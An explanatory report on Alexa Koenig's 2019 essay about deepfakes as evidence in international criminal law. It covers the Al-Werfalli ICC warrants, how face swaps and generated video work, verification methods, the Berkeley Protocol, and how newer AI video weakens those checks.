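# Alexa Koenig's 2019 Essay on Deepfakes and International Criminal Law

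## Online video as evidence of war crimes before the essay, 2011 to 2019

*Half the Truth is Often a Great Lie* is a short essay by Alexa Koenig, who then ran the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It appeared in August 2019 in AJIL Unbound, the online companion to the American Journal of International Law. Koenig argues that deepfakes threaten lawyers' trust in footage found online just as international courts are learning to use it. She thinks lawyers can contain the danger mainly by checking each video's source and content against other evidence, with some help from new laws and detection software.

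A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with machine learning so that it appears to show something that did not happen. Koenig spells it "deep fake". She takes her title from a line Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1758.

### The court and its rules of evidence

The essay is mostly about the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The ICC's founding treaty, the *Statute of the International Criminal Court*, or Rome Statute, makes it a permanent court for the gravest international crimes. It has no police force and complements national courts, acting where states do not genuinely pursue a case themselves.

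The International Criminal Court's rules of evidence are loose by American standards. Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute lets judges rule on any item after considering, among other things, its probative value and any prejudice it may cause to a fair trial. In *Open Source Evidence and the International Criminal Court*, Koenig and the researcher Nikita Mehandru describe this as a three-part test. The item must be relevant, meaning it makes a disputed fact more or less probable. It must have probative value, which depends on how reliable it is and how far it could sway the decision on an issue. And it must not prejudice the rights of the accused. The preferred way to prove reliability is authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. For a video, this means establishing where it came from and whether anyone has altered it.

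However, nothing in article 69 makes admission depend on authentication. Contrario ICL's *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (2026) points out that article 69(4) has no chain-of-custody rule either, and that the court's procedural rules let judges "assess freely all evidence". According to the Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence*, no international rule deals specifically with digital material. Article 69(7) excludes some evidence that was collected illegally or abusively. An undetected forged video could therefore be admitted quite easily. The judges would then have to decide how much to believe it, relying on whatever checking the two sides had done.

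### Why investigators turned to footage online

The court needed new kinds of evidence because it repeatedly had trouble obtaining the older kinds. Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor who worked in the ICC prosecutor's office from 2007 to 2009, describes the problems in *User-Generated Evidence* (2018). In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, investigators and anyone who seemed to be helping them faced threats. In Darfur, the prosecutor's staff never reached the crime scenes, and the Sudanese government threatened them with death. In 2014 the prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, for lack of evidence. Seventeen witnesses in the Kenyan cases had changed their minds about testifying because of threats and intimidation.

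Using local go-betweens to find witnesses went badly too. On the opening day of the court's first trial, against the Congolese warlord Thomas Lubanga, a former child soldier took back his testimony and said that a go-between had manipulated him. The judges convicted Lubanga in 2012 without relying on any of the former child soldiers the prosecution had called. They relied partly on video of strikingly young recruits instead. In a second article, *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, Mehandru and Koenig cite the prosecutor's finding that someone may have interfered with witnesses in eight of the court's first nine cases.

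Meanwhile, cameras had spread almost everywhere. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, cheaper smartphones followed, and by 2016 mobile broadband networks covered 84 percent of the world's population. After the 2011 uprising in Syria, human rights organisations struggled to get researchers into the country, but ordinary Syrians were uploading enormous amounts of atrocity footage. Hamilton writes that most of it was no use in court because there was usually no way to verify it. Files from social media platforms are harder to verify because, as Mehandru and Koenig note, they have often lost their metadata, the embedded record of when, where and how a device made them.

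One response was to record data that would help verify a video later. Two free phone apps, eyeWitness to Atrocities and CameraV, save location data with each video and compute a hash value, a short code that will almost certainly no longer match if anyone changes the file. By July 2017 eyeWitness had collected 1,200 items, or about seventy hours of footage. Mehandru and Koenig report that the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence from the war, had meanwhile gathered more than 1.4 million videos. Recordings with a good provenance (a documented history from the camera to the courtroom) were therefore a tiny share of what existed, and a forger would have had far more opportunity to pass off a fake among the rest.

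Lawyers use two overlapping terms for this material. *Open source information* is information that any member of the public can get by observation, request or purchase, such as a video on a public Facebook page. *User-generated evidence* is material recorded by ordinary people on personal devices and then used in legal proceedings, whether or not it went online. A phone video that a witness sends privately to an investigator is user-generated but not open source. Hamilton, who introduced the second term, limits it to recordings made to help hold someone to account. Yet she counts the footage in the Al-Werfalli case as an example, which is hard to reconcile with her definition because whoever filmed those killings seems to have been proud of them.

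### The Al-Werfalli warrants

Mahmoud Al-Werfalli was a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite Libyan unit that fought in Benghazi on the side of General Khalifa Haftar. The ICC had jurisdiction because the UN Security Council had referred Libya to the court's prosecutor in February 2011. The ICC's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017), dated 15 August, accused him of murder as a war crime for 33 deaths in seven incidents between June 2016 and July 2017.

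The 2017 warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli was the first ICC warrant to cite videos from social media as a basis for charges. The court had seen video before, including in the Lubanga trial, and amateur footage was part of the record in the case of Ahmad Al Mahdi, which ended in 2016. Al Mahdi pleaded guilty and the defence agreed to the footage, so the judges never had to rule on it.

For each incident, the warrant describes a video and gives the date it appeared online. In the first three incidents, Al-Werfalli shoots people himself. In the next three, he sweeps a raised arm downwards, which the judges took to be an order to fire. In the last, he reads a document he calls a decree and directs the killing of twenty prisoners. That video went online on 23 July 2017, and the prosecutor applied for the warrant nine days later, on 1 August. The head of investigations at the prosecutor's office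 had said that ICC investigators usually reach a crime scene many years after the event.

In the warrant, the judges listed witness interviews, internal orders, and reports by international organisations, NGOs and research centres, as well as the videos. Some accounts overstated the videos' role. 9BR Chambers' *Social Media Content Used as Evidence in ICC Arrest Warrant*, a note from a set of London barristers, described the warrant as "based entirely" on social media. The judges' account of the seven killings does rely very heavily on the videos, and the warrant does not discuss whether they are authentic.

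It was also unclear who had posted them. Opinio Juris' *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (2017), a blog post from the same week, noted that at least some of the material seemed to come from the brigade's own media centre, but that a third party could have posted the rest. Justice Info, a news site, reported in *ICC issues arrest warrant for Libyan strongman ally* that Al-Werfalli's troops had filmed and posted the videos themselves. Who posted them matters for authentication because a unit can disown videos it posted itself less easily than a clip from an enemy's account.

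The ICC's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018), dated 4 July, added ten deaths that took place on 24 January 2018 outside a Benghazi mosque, where a double bombing had killed at least thirty people the day before. This time the judges considered whether the footage was authentic. The prosecutor had submitted a report by experts at an independent institute, who found no trace of forgery in the places, weapons or people shown, and a witness confirmed the location.

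The video alone could not establish who the gunman was. He wears camouflage and has his back to the camera for most of it, and the judges accepted that his facial features do not identify him. They relied on other evidence to identify him. A spokesman for Haftar's forces had said publicly that Al-Werfalli admitted the killings, a letter apparently from Haftar confirmed it, and a UN report gave further support. The prosecutor would still have had a case without the video.

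Both warrants for Al-Werfalli's arrest required only "reasonable grounds to believe" that he had committed the crimes, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. He was still at large when Koenig's essay appeared, so no defence lawyer had yet challenged the footage in court.

### How a generative adversarial network makes a face swap

Koenig describes deepfakes as the product of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. This is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. The numbers start out random, and training consists of nudging them, example by example, until the output improves. In a GAN the training runs like this:

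1. The forger collects many real images of the person to be imitated.
2. One network, the generator, produces an image of its own. The first attempts are hopeless.
3. The other network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates for each the probability that it is real. It then learns which ones it got wrong and adjusts its numbers.
4. The generator gets the discriminator's estimates for its images, and adjusts its own numbers in whatever direction would have raised them.
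5. The two repeat this a great many times. Ideally they stop when the discriminator can do no better than guess, and gives real and generated images alike a probability of about one half.

For a face swap, the generator takes each frame of an existing video in turn and returns it with a different face, which has to match the original face's angle and expression.

Koenig's description is a little too narrow. The face-swapping programs that amateurs used from late 2017 mostly relied on a simpler design, the autoencoder, which compresses a face into a short code and then rebuilds it. A program can train one compressor on two people's faces, with a separate rebuilder for each person. If it then compresses the first person's face and feeds the code into the second person's rebuilder, it produces the second person's face with the first person's expression. Some versions added a discriminator to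 sharpen the picture.

Forgers needed a lot of pictures. A New York Times reporter who tried a program called FakeApp used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and the result was only semi-realistic. He needed help from someone with experience to make a convincing video of himself as the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel. In 2019, someone who wanted to frame a commander for an execution would, in practice, still have needed footage of an execution, real or staged, because a face swap changes only the face.

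### Chesney and Citron on deepfakes

The reporter's experiment comes from *Deep Fakes*, an article by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron that Koenig draws on more than any other. They posted a draft online in July 2018, and the California Law Review published the final version in 2019. Koenig worked from the manuscript and called it the most thorough analysis to date.

Chesney and Citron expected deepfake technology to spread quickly because making a deepfake takes little more than know-how, which is hard to contain. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require plutonium, which is scarce enough that governments can slow their spread. Chesney and Citron also expected the fakes to circulate fast, because people pass on what others seem to believe, are drawn to novel and negative news, and mostly hear from people who agree with them. They describe possible harms ranging from blackmail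 and fake pornography to rigged elections and diplomatic crises, and one of their examples is a fake video of soldiers murdering civilians in a war zone.

Most of these harms were predictions. The deepfakes that the article could document were largely pornographic face swaps and demonstrations. It opens with a doctored picture of the gun-control campaigner Emma González tearing up the US Constitution, which it describes as a poor fake. Mehandru and Koenig treat deepfakes as one of several common pitfalls in human rights work, and list them after old footage with a false date or place, staged scenes, and ordinary photo editing.

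The article's most influential idea is the *liar's dividend*, Chesney and Citron's name for the benefit wrongdoers gain when the existence of deepfakes lets them dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because people who know that video can be faked are more likely to believe someone who says a real recording is fake. For a war crimes court, this may be a more serious problem than fabricated video, since any defendant can try the tactic against any video without having to make a fake. Koenig never uses the phrase, but she quotes the same article on "truth decay and trust decay".

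### Koenig's position in 2019

Koenig had spent years trying to get this kind of evidence into court. She ran the Human Rights Center and had co-founded its Human Rights Investigations Lab, where students found and verified online material for human rights groups and legal cases. The center was also leading an international effort to write common standards for such investigations, which were due out in late 2019 and later published as the Berkeley Protocol. She therefore had an interest in the method surviving, and she writes in the essay that online investigation has "tremendous promise" before she discusses fakes.

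Koenig's essay appeared in a symposium on how non-state actors can use new technology to prevent atrocities. The editors, van den Herik and Huneeus, present it in the *Introduction to the Symposium on Non-State Actors and New Technologies* (2019) as a study of one risk in work that volunteers and NGOs increasingly do for courts. Hamilton contributed a piece on the decline of foreign news bureaus, and Emma Irving contributed one on hate speech on social media. Nancy Combs wrote about evidence that outsiders collect for prosecutors, and argued that the ICC relied on these outsiders because states gave it too little support.

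## What the essay argues and proposes

Koenig begins with one of the Al-Werfalli videos, in which the commander walks along a row of three kneeling prisoners and shoots each of them. She asks what would happen if someone had altered such a video so that Al-Werfalli appeared to commit killings that his opponents had carried out. She thinks this is unlikely in his case, but courts have started to rely on footage like this. If they relied on a fake, she argues, the harm could range from a false conviction to a loss of trust in whole fields, including journalism, human rights work and law.

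By late 2018, Koenig writes, people were uploading more than five hundred hours of video to YouTube every minute (her source is a 2015 forecast). International lawyers, who had too few images of atrocities a few years earlier, now had difficulty finding what mattered. Important evidence may look dull, such as a satellite image of a bare patch of earth that suggests a mass grave, or a photograph of two people smoking that ties a commander to a soldier who did the killing. Koenig does not connect this with deepfakes, but a forged photograph of two people smoking would attract much less suspicion than a forged image of an execution, and it might do as much damage in a trial about who commanded whom.

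Koenig gives three reasons why deepfakes are hard to detect. Lawyers have no training in checking images. Deep learning tools keep getting better and cheaper, so more people can make convincing fakes. Trust in facts, and in the people who report them, is falling while malicious actors spread lies. The third reason is out of place, because falling trust makes it harder to persuade people that a genuine video is genuine but doesn't make a fake harder to spot. She proposes legal, educational and technical remedies.

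### Punishing people who make and spread fakes

Koenig proposes deterring malicious deepfakes by making the people who create and distribute them legally liable. She wants to allow harmless ones, such as the digital Princess Leia in the Star Wars film Rogue One. She relies on the American free-speech scholar Marc Jonathan Blitz for where to draw the line between the two.

Blitz's (2018) *Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News* starts from *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. The justices disagreed about much, but Blitz reads them all as accepting that the government may punish lies that cause certain recognised harms, such as fraud, defamation and perjury, and that lies about politics, history and other matters of public concern otherwise get strong protection.

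Blitz suggests adding to this rule so that governments might get more power over lies that are also forgeries, which imitate something people normally trust, like a newspaper or a recording. A reader who doubts a tweet can wait for video of the event, but once anyone can fabricate the video, it is hard to see what the reader could rely on instead. Blitz compares such forgeries to impersonating a police officer, which American law can punish even if nobody loses money.

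Koenig makes Blitz's argument sound firmer than it is. She says he argues that a deepfake "should" lose protection when it is a forgery, but he writes that fake news "may lose protection, I suggest". He adds that courts would struggle to separate the forged medium from the message, which must stay free, and that film-makers have good uses for the same technology. Koenig also credits him with distinguishing fakes that harm "persons and property" from those that do not. That phrase comes from his account of John Locke's theory of government, and a test based on harm differs from his forgery test. If someone posted a fabricated execution video and nobody lost money, safety or reputation, a government could not punish whoever made it under a harm test, but might be able to under Blitz's.

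For the international side, Koenig draws on David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. Kaye (2018), in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, sets out the conditions that any restriction of speech must meet under human rights law. The restriction must rest on a clear and public law, be the least intrusive way of reaching its goal, and serve a goal from a short list that includes other people's rights, national security and public order.

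Koenig argues that legal responses have to take account of online platforms' control over what circulates. Kaye writes mainly about how platforms use AI to rank, filter and target content, and he warns that automated filters judge context poorly and tend to remove too much. This complicates Koenig's argument, because a platform under legal pressure to take down fake execution videos would probably delete some real ones too, perhaps before any investigator had saved a copy.

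Koenig finds the national laws of the time piecemeal and narrow. As an example, she says a British bill included penalties for pornographic deepfakes, although the Guardian headline in her footnote reports only a call for the bill to include them. She wants countries to coordinate because the internet crosses borders, but does not say which body would organise this.

Liability would do little against the forger in her example. Chesney and Citron explain in *Deep Fakes* that a careful distributor can hide behind anonymity software such as Tor, that a file's metadata may not identify its maker, and that a maker abroad may be beyond the reach of the courts. All three problems are likely in a civil war, and the threat of a lawsuit would probably not deter a militia trying to frame an enemy for murder.

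### Detection software and visible flaws

Koenig calls detection software a promising first step. She names InVID, an online tool for checking the integrity of photographs and videos, and two programs from Gfycat, a website that hosted short looping clips.

Gfycat's two programs, Maru and Angora, worked as a pair, according to Vice's *AI-Moderators Fighting AI-Generated Porn Is the Harbinger of the Fake News Apocalypse*. Maru recognised faces, and flagged a clip if the face looked like a celebrity's but not quite right. If Maru was unsure, Angora searched the web for the original footage and compared the faces in the two. A mismatch meant that somebody had altered the clip. This worked only if the person's real face or the original footage was already online. Gfycat told Vice it assumed that people made deepfakes only from famous sources, but that would not be a safe assumption for deepfakes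 of a militia commander.

The programs were unreliable even with celebrities. Gfycat started removing deepfakes in January 2018. Six months later, Vice's *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working* reported that some of the best-known fakes were still on the site. A reporter uploaded one again, and it was still there several hours later. Koenig's 2019 essay does not mention this.

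She also suggests checking videos for visible flaws, such as eyes that stay open too long. People blink about 17 times a minute, according to The Register's *The eyes have it* (2018), so a thirty-second clip should contain eight or nine blinks. Early face swaps lacked normal blinking because forgers trained their programs on photographs, and few photographs show people with their eyes shut. *In Ictu Oculi*, by Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), proposed a detection method based on this. A few weeks after the three researchers put a draft online, they received anonymous emails with links to deepfakes that blinked more normally. Schneier's *Detecting Fake Videos* (2018) quotes this from an October 2018 Wired article, which Koenig herself cites for the blinking test. Her own source had therefore reported, ten months before her essay, that forgers had fixed the flaw.

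Koenig passes on a warning from Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, that no detection method is perfect and that forgers will design their fakes to defeat the detectors. Chesney and Citron report a gloomier view from Farid, that a tool able to tell real from fake conclusively was "decades away". Forgers who use a generative adversarial network can adapt easily, because if they have a copy of a detector, they can add it to the training as a second test and continue until the fakes pass.

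### Checking the source, then the content

Koenig puts most of her trust in training. She wants investigators to keep "multiple working hypotheses" about a video, which would mean treating it as possibly genuine, misdated, staged or altered until evidence rules some of these out. She calls law schools "woefully unprepared" to teach this, but says the skills are not hard to learn. She points to a textbook she co-edited, *Digital Witness*. The method is to ask first whether the source is reliable, and then whether the content agrees with other evidence.

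In Koenig's hypothetical, with some details added here, an anonymous account posts a short video and claims in the caption that a named commander shot three prisoners near Benghazi at 9:30 a.m. on 20 July. The killings did happen there and then, but a rival unit carried them out, and a forger has put the commander's face on the gunman.

An investigator would first check whether anyone has relied on the account's owner before. If not, the investigator would look for the same profile picture, phone number or username on other accounts that regularly post from Benghazi. A long local history would suggest that the uploader could have been there, but it would not show that they filmed the video rather than copied it. A member of the militia that made the fake may well have one too. The lack of a history proves little, since people who film killings in a war have good reasons to hide.

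The platform has probably removed the metadata. If the investigator can find the uploader and get the original file, its metadata might give a time and a device, but Koenig warns that people can fake metadata and treats it only as a lead. Computing a hash value at this point would reveal any later tampering. However, Dashti (2026) points out in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* that a hash cannot show that the file was authentic when someone first created or uploaded it.

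Without metadata, the investigator can turn to geolocation, working out where the video was filmed by matching the wall, the road and the skyline to satellite images and other photographs. Shadows can then help establish the time, because on flat ground an object's height and the length of its shadow give the sun's angle above the horizon. If the gunman's shadow is as long as he is tall, the sun is at 45 degrees. Near Benghazi on 20 July, that happens at about half past nine in the morning, with shadows pointing roughly west, and again at about four in the afternoon, with shadows pointing roughly east. Shadows could therefore disprove a caption that was wrong by several hours, but they could not establish the date, because the sun follows almost the same path in late May.

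Weather records can help check a video's date, but mostly when the weather is unusual. Rain in the video on a day with no recorded rain would cast serious doubt on the caption. A clear sky over Libya in July would do little to confirm the date, because it would match nearly every day of the month.

So far the fake has passed every test of its content, because the killing did happen at that place and time. A reverse image search is the first check that could catch it. The investigator takes stills from the video and looks for earlier copies online. If the rival unit posted its own footage, the search may find the original, with the same wall and prisoners but a different face. The same kind of search can also catch old footage with a new caption. In 2019, mainstream news outlets showed a video of a supposed Turkish attack in northern Syria that turned out to come from a gun range in Kentucky.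 But a search finds only what is online, so it may find nothing if the forger took the footage from a captured phone.

The investigator would also look for posts by other people who were nearby. A second video that showed the gunman's real face would expose the fake. But most posts would be vaguer. Someone might write that they heard shots, or that soldiers had killed prisoners by the road. Such posts would confirm that the killing happened, but a careless investigator might think they also confirmed the gunman's identity.

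Koenig's "gold standard" is to compare documentary, physical and testimonial evidence. The bodies and cartridges could confirm how many people died and how, and perhaps what kind of gun was used. They would be little help in identifying the shooter unless someone recovered the gun. A survivor could say who fired or which unit controlled the road, and military records might show that the commander was in another town. Such testimony and records are the evidence most likely to clear him, but also the kind that the International Criminal Court had the most trouble getting.

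### When agreement between records proves little

Koenig's best argument is that a fake has to agree with many records that the forger does not control. For illustration, if an entirely fabricated scene had a one in five chance of matching each of five unrelated records, its chance of matching all five would be (1/5)^5, or 1 in 3,125. The chance falls quickly with each extra record.

This arithmetic doesn't work for a face swap, which takes the place, shadows and weather together from real footage. The three apparent confirmations therefore amount to one, and none of them concerns the face. Koenig ends the essay by describing a deepfake as a mixture of real images of two people, and connects this to Franklin's line about half the truth. Most of her content checks test only what is real in that mixture. An investigator would do better to ask what a forger had a reason to change, and to give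 most weight to records that bear on that.

Koenig admits that forgers could corrupt the other records too. In the long run, she writes, groups that seem unconnected could plant doctored posts that support each other, "but even then contradictory content will often be available". She gives no evidence for "often", and how often such content is available must depend on the event. If soldiers fire on a crowd in a city square, dozens of phones may record it. A forger would have to contend with all of those recordings, because an investigator needs only one clear contradiction. At a roadside execution, the killers may be the only people filming, and Al-Werfalli's men seem to have filmed at least some of the killings in the warrants.

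Contradictions can also be faked. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine video could plant a doctored copy with a different face, and the investigator would then have to work out which came first. Real contradictions still have to be found, often by the defence if the prosecution is relying on a fake video. Dashti notes that authenticating a video can require original files, platform records and expert testimony, which defence teams may not be able to afford.

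Koenig also argues that journalists are in much greater danger of being fooled than international lawyers, because a journalist may have only minutes to judge a video. Extra time does make lawyers harder to fool, but prosecutors do not always take years, as the first Al-Werfalli warrant showed. Lawyers also check videos against published news stories. If a fake fools a reporter on the first day, the reporter's story may turn up a year later as apparently independent support for it.

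### What Koenig leaves out

Having more time does not stop a defendant from calling a genuine video fake. Koenig does not discuss the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. This omission matters for her main proposal because she wants to train lay people as well as professionals, and public warnings about deepfakes increase the dividend. Her whole method would teach people how to confirm that a video is real, but those who heard only the warning might just become more doubtful.

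Koenig does not say what should happen in the courtroom either. Her legal remedies concern people who make and distribute fakes. She does not address the questions a judge must decide when a party alleges that a video is fake: how much that party must offer before the court looks into it, what the side relying on the video must then show, and whether to call experts.

Koenig also does not discuss recording a video's provenance from the moment of filming, although phone apps that did this already existed and Chesney and Citron mention several projects to build such systems. Such an app would have been a direct answer to her opening question, because if someone swapped the face in a video after filming, the video's hash value would no longer match the one the app had stored. But it would not have helped with the millions of videos already online. The essay is only six pages long, and Koenig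 says in a footnote that other kinds of response are beyond its scope.

Other writers have credited Koenig with more than she wrote. In their introduction to the symposium, van den Herik and Huneeus say she argues that malicious actors can use deepfakes to "suppress or falsify evidence", but she discusses only falsifying it. Dashti credits her with explaining that deepfakes could "undermine trust in authentic open-source evidence". This is partly right, since Koenig does worry that lawyers will stop trusting the videos they find, but the danger she describes is that fakes will fool people. She never describes a defendant dismissing a real video as a deepfake, which is Chesney and Citron's argument.

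## How verification has held up against newer AI video, 2020 to 2026

### The Berkeley Protocol

In 2020, Koenig's center and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) jointly published an advance version of the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which contained the common standards the center had been drafting in 2019. Koenig sat on the three-person coordinating committee, and the drafters held more than 150 consultations. The cover shows a deepfake satellite image. OHCHR published the final edition in 2022, and it is available in English, Spanish and French.

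To meet the protocol's minimum standard for evidence in court, an investigator who finds a video of a killing on a social media page records the page's web address, saves its source code, and captures an image of the whole page with the date and time. Best practice is to save much more, including the video file, any metadata, the comments, the uploader's details, the collector's name and a hash value. The investigator then stores one copy that nobody may alter, does all analysis on other copies, and logs everyone who handles the material.

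These rules deal well with the risk that a platform will delete the video or that someone will tamper with it after collection. They do not help if the video was already fake when the investigator found it. In the protocol's pages on preservation, "authenticity" means only that an item has not changed since collection, and OHCHR notes that lawyers use the word differently.

Investigators have to catch such a fake at the verification stage. Koenig's 2019 method was to check the source and then the content, and the protocol adds a technical analysis of the file. It warns that the earliest copy online may not be the original, because people often share videos privately first. It also advises special caution in identifying people by their features, which usually takes a forensic expert. Face swaps are a good reason for that caution because they change the features used to identify someone.

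In a 2023 *Q&A* with the Columbia Journalism Review, Koenig explained that the protocol names no platforms or tools because it would otherwise have been obsolete before it was finished. This has kept the protocol usable, but each team has to write its own detailed procedures and work out how well a given check still works against the latest fakes.

Koenig mentioned fully fabricated material in the interview, but did not discuss generative AI. Her main example was "Syrian Hero Boy", a video of a boy rescuing a girl under fire, which a director had staged on a film set in Malta and posted anonymously. Some news outlets ran it as real. Others held back because they did not know enough about who had posted it. Checking who posted a video does not depend on how the video looks, so it should work about as well against AI video as against staged video. Its weakness, as in 2019, is that many people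 who post genuine atrocity footage are also anonymous.

Verification training has spread, though unevenly. Students at Koenig's lab have verified footage for partners such as Amnesty International and the UN since 2016. WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video, includes a guide to open source techniques for judges in its resource collection *Deepfakes, Synthetic Media and Generative AI*. Koenig said in 2023 that journalists with little time or money often felt they could not take on the extra training.

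### Who gets to do the checking

Professional standards also had a drawback, according to Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) in *Digital Evidence*. Expertise moved away from the communities that had filmed the abuses and towards institutions in the Global North, because the people who wrote the standards were trying to satisfy international courts. Hamilton introduced the term "user-generated evidence", and Okeowo works at WITNESS, which was involved in both of the cases they describe.

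In the first, WITNESS trained members of the Rohingya, the Muslim minority that Myanmar's army attacked in 2017, to archive and catalogue videos of the attacks. The archivists knew that Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung were separate places, though an outsider might have taken them for two spellings of one name. Even the archivists had trouble finding some villages on a digital map, because the army had razed them and Google Maps used the government's names. People who remembered where the villages had stood went there and sent back the coordinates, which an investigator could not have worked out from satellite images alone.

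The second case is from Nigeria. On 20 October 2020, security forces fired on protesters at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos, and a witness streamed the shooting live. The government denied that anyone had died, and a minister accused the witness of spreading fake news. The protesters had plenty of footage but could not effectively defend it. Four weeks later, CNN published an investigation that supported the videos and linked bullet casings from the scene to weapons the army commonly used. Many activists felt vindicated, but Hamilton and Okeowo think it is a problem that they had to wait for CNN.

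Hamilton and Okeowo want communities to have cheaper access to advanced tools, but they say the biggest need is for basic skills such as reverse image search. Some communities told WITNESS that elaborate visualisations made with AI made local audiences more suspicious. The Nigerian case is weak support for the argument about basic skills, because CNN relied partly on physical evidence and a reverse image search would not have answered the minister. These searches are good at catching old footage with a new caption, which people still post often, but they are much less useful against fabricated scenes.

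### From face swaps to generated scenes

Koenig described a deepfake as real images of one person merged with real images of another. Text-to-video models such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released in 2025, can produce a moving scene from a written description, so a forger no longer needs source images. Most such models work by diffusion. Developers add random noise to real videos until nothing is recognisable, and train a neural network to remove the noise a little at a time. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, using the text to guide each one towards a scene that matches the description.

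A forger can also use inpainting, in which a model regenerates one patch of a real video. The two techniques weaken different checks.

Generated scenes weaken reverse image search more than any other verification method. Unlike a face swap, a generated scene has no original to find, so the search returns nothing, just as it does for genuine footage that nobody has posted before. Looking for visible flaws has also become less useful. The blinking test doesn't apply to a video of an explosion, and newer models keep light and movement consistent over longer shots. Weather records were never strong evidence, and a forger can now look up the day's weather and include it in the prompt.

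Checks of location and shadows held up better, at least at first. After Sora 2 came out, WITNESS staff judged in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* (OSINT is short for open source intelligence) that video models generally could not reproduce a real place accurately enough to survive rigorous checking. An investigator could still find a building in the wrong place or inconsistent shadows. The staff did not expect this to last, and developers have released better models since.

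Koenig also relied on posts by other witnesses, assuming that a forger would find it hard to fake several. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a montage of four clips presented as security-camera footage of Israeli strikes on Iranian military sites, which showed signs of AI generation or manipulation. Consistency between clips is weak corroboration if one person could have made them all quickly.

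Inpainting has nearly the opposite effect. The street, the shadows and the weather are all real, so they pass every check. Reverse image search becomes useful again if the unaltered version is online. Any visible flaws are confined to one small area and are easy to miss. Wojciak and anlen, who both work at WITNESS, found such edits exceptionally difficult to detect in two still images from 2025. One showed Nigerian officials at the Tokyo International Conference on African Development, and the other showed Ukrainian children holding signs that referred to the Azov military unit.

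Face swaps already had this advantage, but they changed only who was in the video, whereas inpainting lets a forger change the events it shows. In a war crimes case, a forger could add a rifle beside a murdered civilian to make him look like a combatant.

Some investigators have also started to use chatbots as a shortcut, which introduces new errors. In tests that WITNESS staff report in the Reuters Institute article, ChatGPT gave two real border crossings as possible locations for an AI-generated video of the Gaza border. The staff also gave Gemini an edited photograph of a supermarket in Kut, Iraq, with a false timestamp of 10:45 a.m. on 15 October 2025. Its answer was that the shadows and street activity fitted the time. The supermarket had burnt down that July, but Gemini's answers mentioned the fire only after the staff asked whether the building still looked like that. Companies have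 since replaced the models tested, but people also make the mistake of checking that the shadows fit the time of day without checking that the building was still standing.

### Two videos from Tehran

On 15 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, Iranian state media released a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tajirish, a district of Tehran. The video showed a damaged six-storey apartment building, wrecked cars and burst water pipes. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened or that it had hurt civilians.

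Online fact-checkers and some forensic experts declared the video genuine. They recognised the buildings and compared the scene with other verified footage, and one investigator worked out the exact coordinates of two strikes. WITNESS then sent the video to specialists in AI detection, who had doubts. Parts of the frame were blurred in a way that suggested inpainting, and the explosion seemed to have an unnatural effect on motorcycles and people crossing the road. The question was still open when WITNESS staff wrote about it.

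The specialists' doubts are not conclusive either. As Wojciak and anlen explain, the clip was a recording of security-camera footage playing on a monitor. Filming a screen removes the original metadata and hides the traces that detection software relies on, and it may well have caused some of the blurring. Many detectors are also designed to analyse faces, so they are ineffective on explosions. Settling the matter would probably require the original file from the camera's owner, which is unlikely to be available when state media control access to it.

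Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison later that month and released its own video of the strike. In the Reuters Institute article, the WITNESS staff cite this video as convincing fabricated footage of a real event and say that major international newsrooms had validated it, but they do not set out the evidence. If they are right, experienced people checked a fake and accepted it, probably in part because the strike was real.

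The WITNESS staff conclude that investigators have been conflating whether an event happened with whether a particular recording of it is genuine. Geolocation and corroboration mostly help establish that the event happened. Investigators could usually treat this as good evidence that the recording was genuine too, because it was hard to fake a video that matched a real event at a real place. That inference is getting weaker as such fakes become easier to make.

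Even when everyone agrees that an event happened, it can matter whether a video of it is fake. If a prosecutor can already prove that a building was hit, the video is useful for whatever else it shows, such as how many people were in the street or whether there were soldiers among them. Other evidence may not cover those details, so a forger could do the most harm by faking them. WITNESS staff similarly say that the risk is greatest when a video is the only source or introduces new claims.

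### What a passed check is worth

The following figures are invented to illustrate how quickly a check can lose its value. Suppose genuine footage passes a check 90 percent of the time and fakes pass it 10 percent of the time. A pass is then nine times as likely with genuine footage as with a fake, so an investigator who starts with even odds is at 9 to 1 after one pass. If the footage also passes a second, independent check of the same quality, the odds rise to 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, which is about a 99 percent probability that it is genuine.

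If forgers get better tools and 80 percent of fakes pass, each pass multiplies the odds that a video is real by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Two passes would raise even odds to about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56 percent. It would take 38 independent passes to get back above 81 to 1. A failed check would still be evidence of a fake, but much weaker evidence than before, because a fake would be only twice as likely as a real video to fail.

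The investigator in the second case has done the same work and seen the same results, so the problem is easy to overlook. A report that says a video "passed geolocation and shadow analysis" reads the same in 2026 as it did in 2019. But a location check may not help detect inpainting at all. An edited video passes as often as the unedited one, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the video was edited.

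### How well people and software spot fakes

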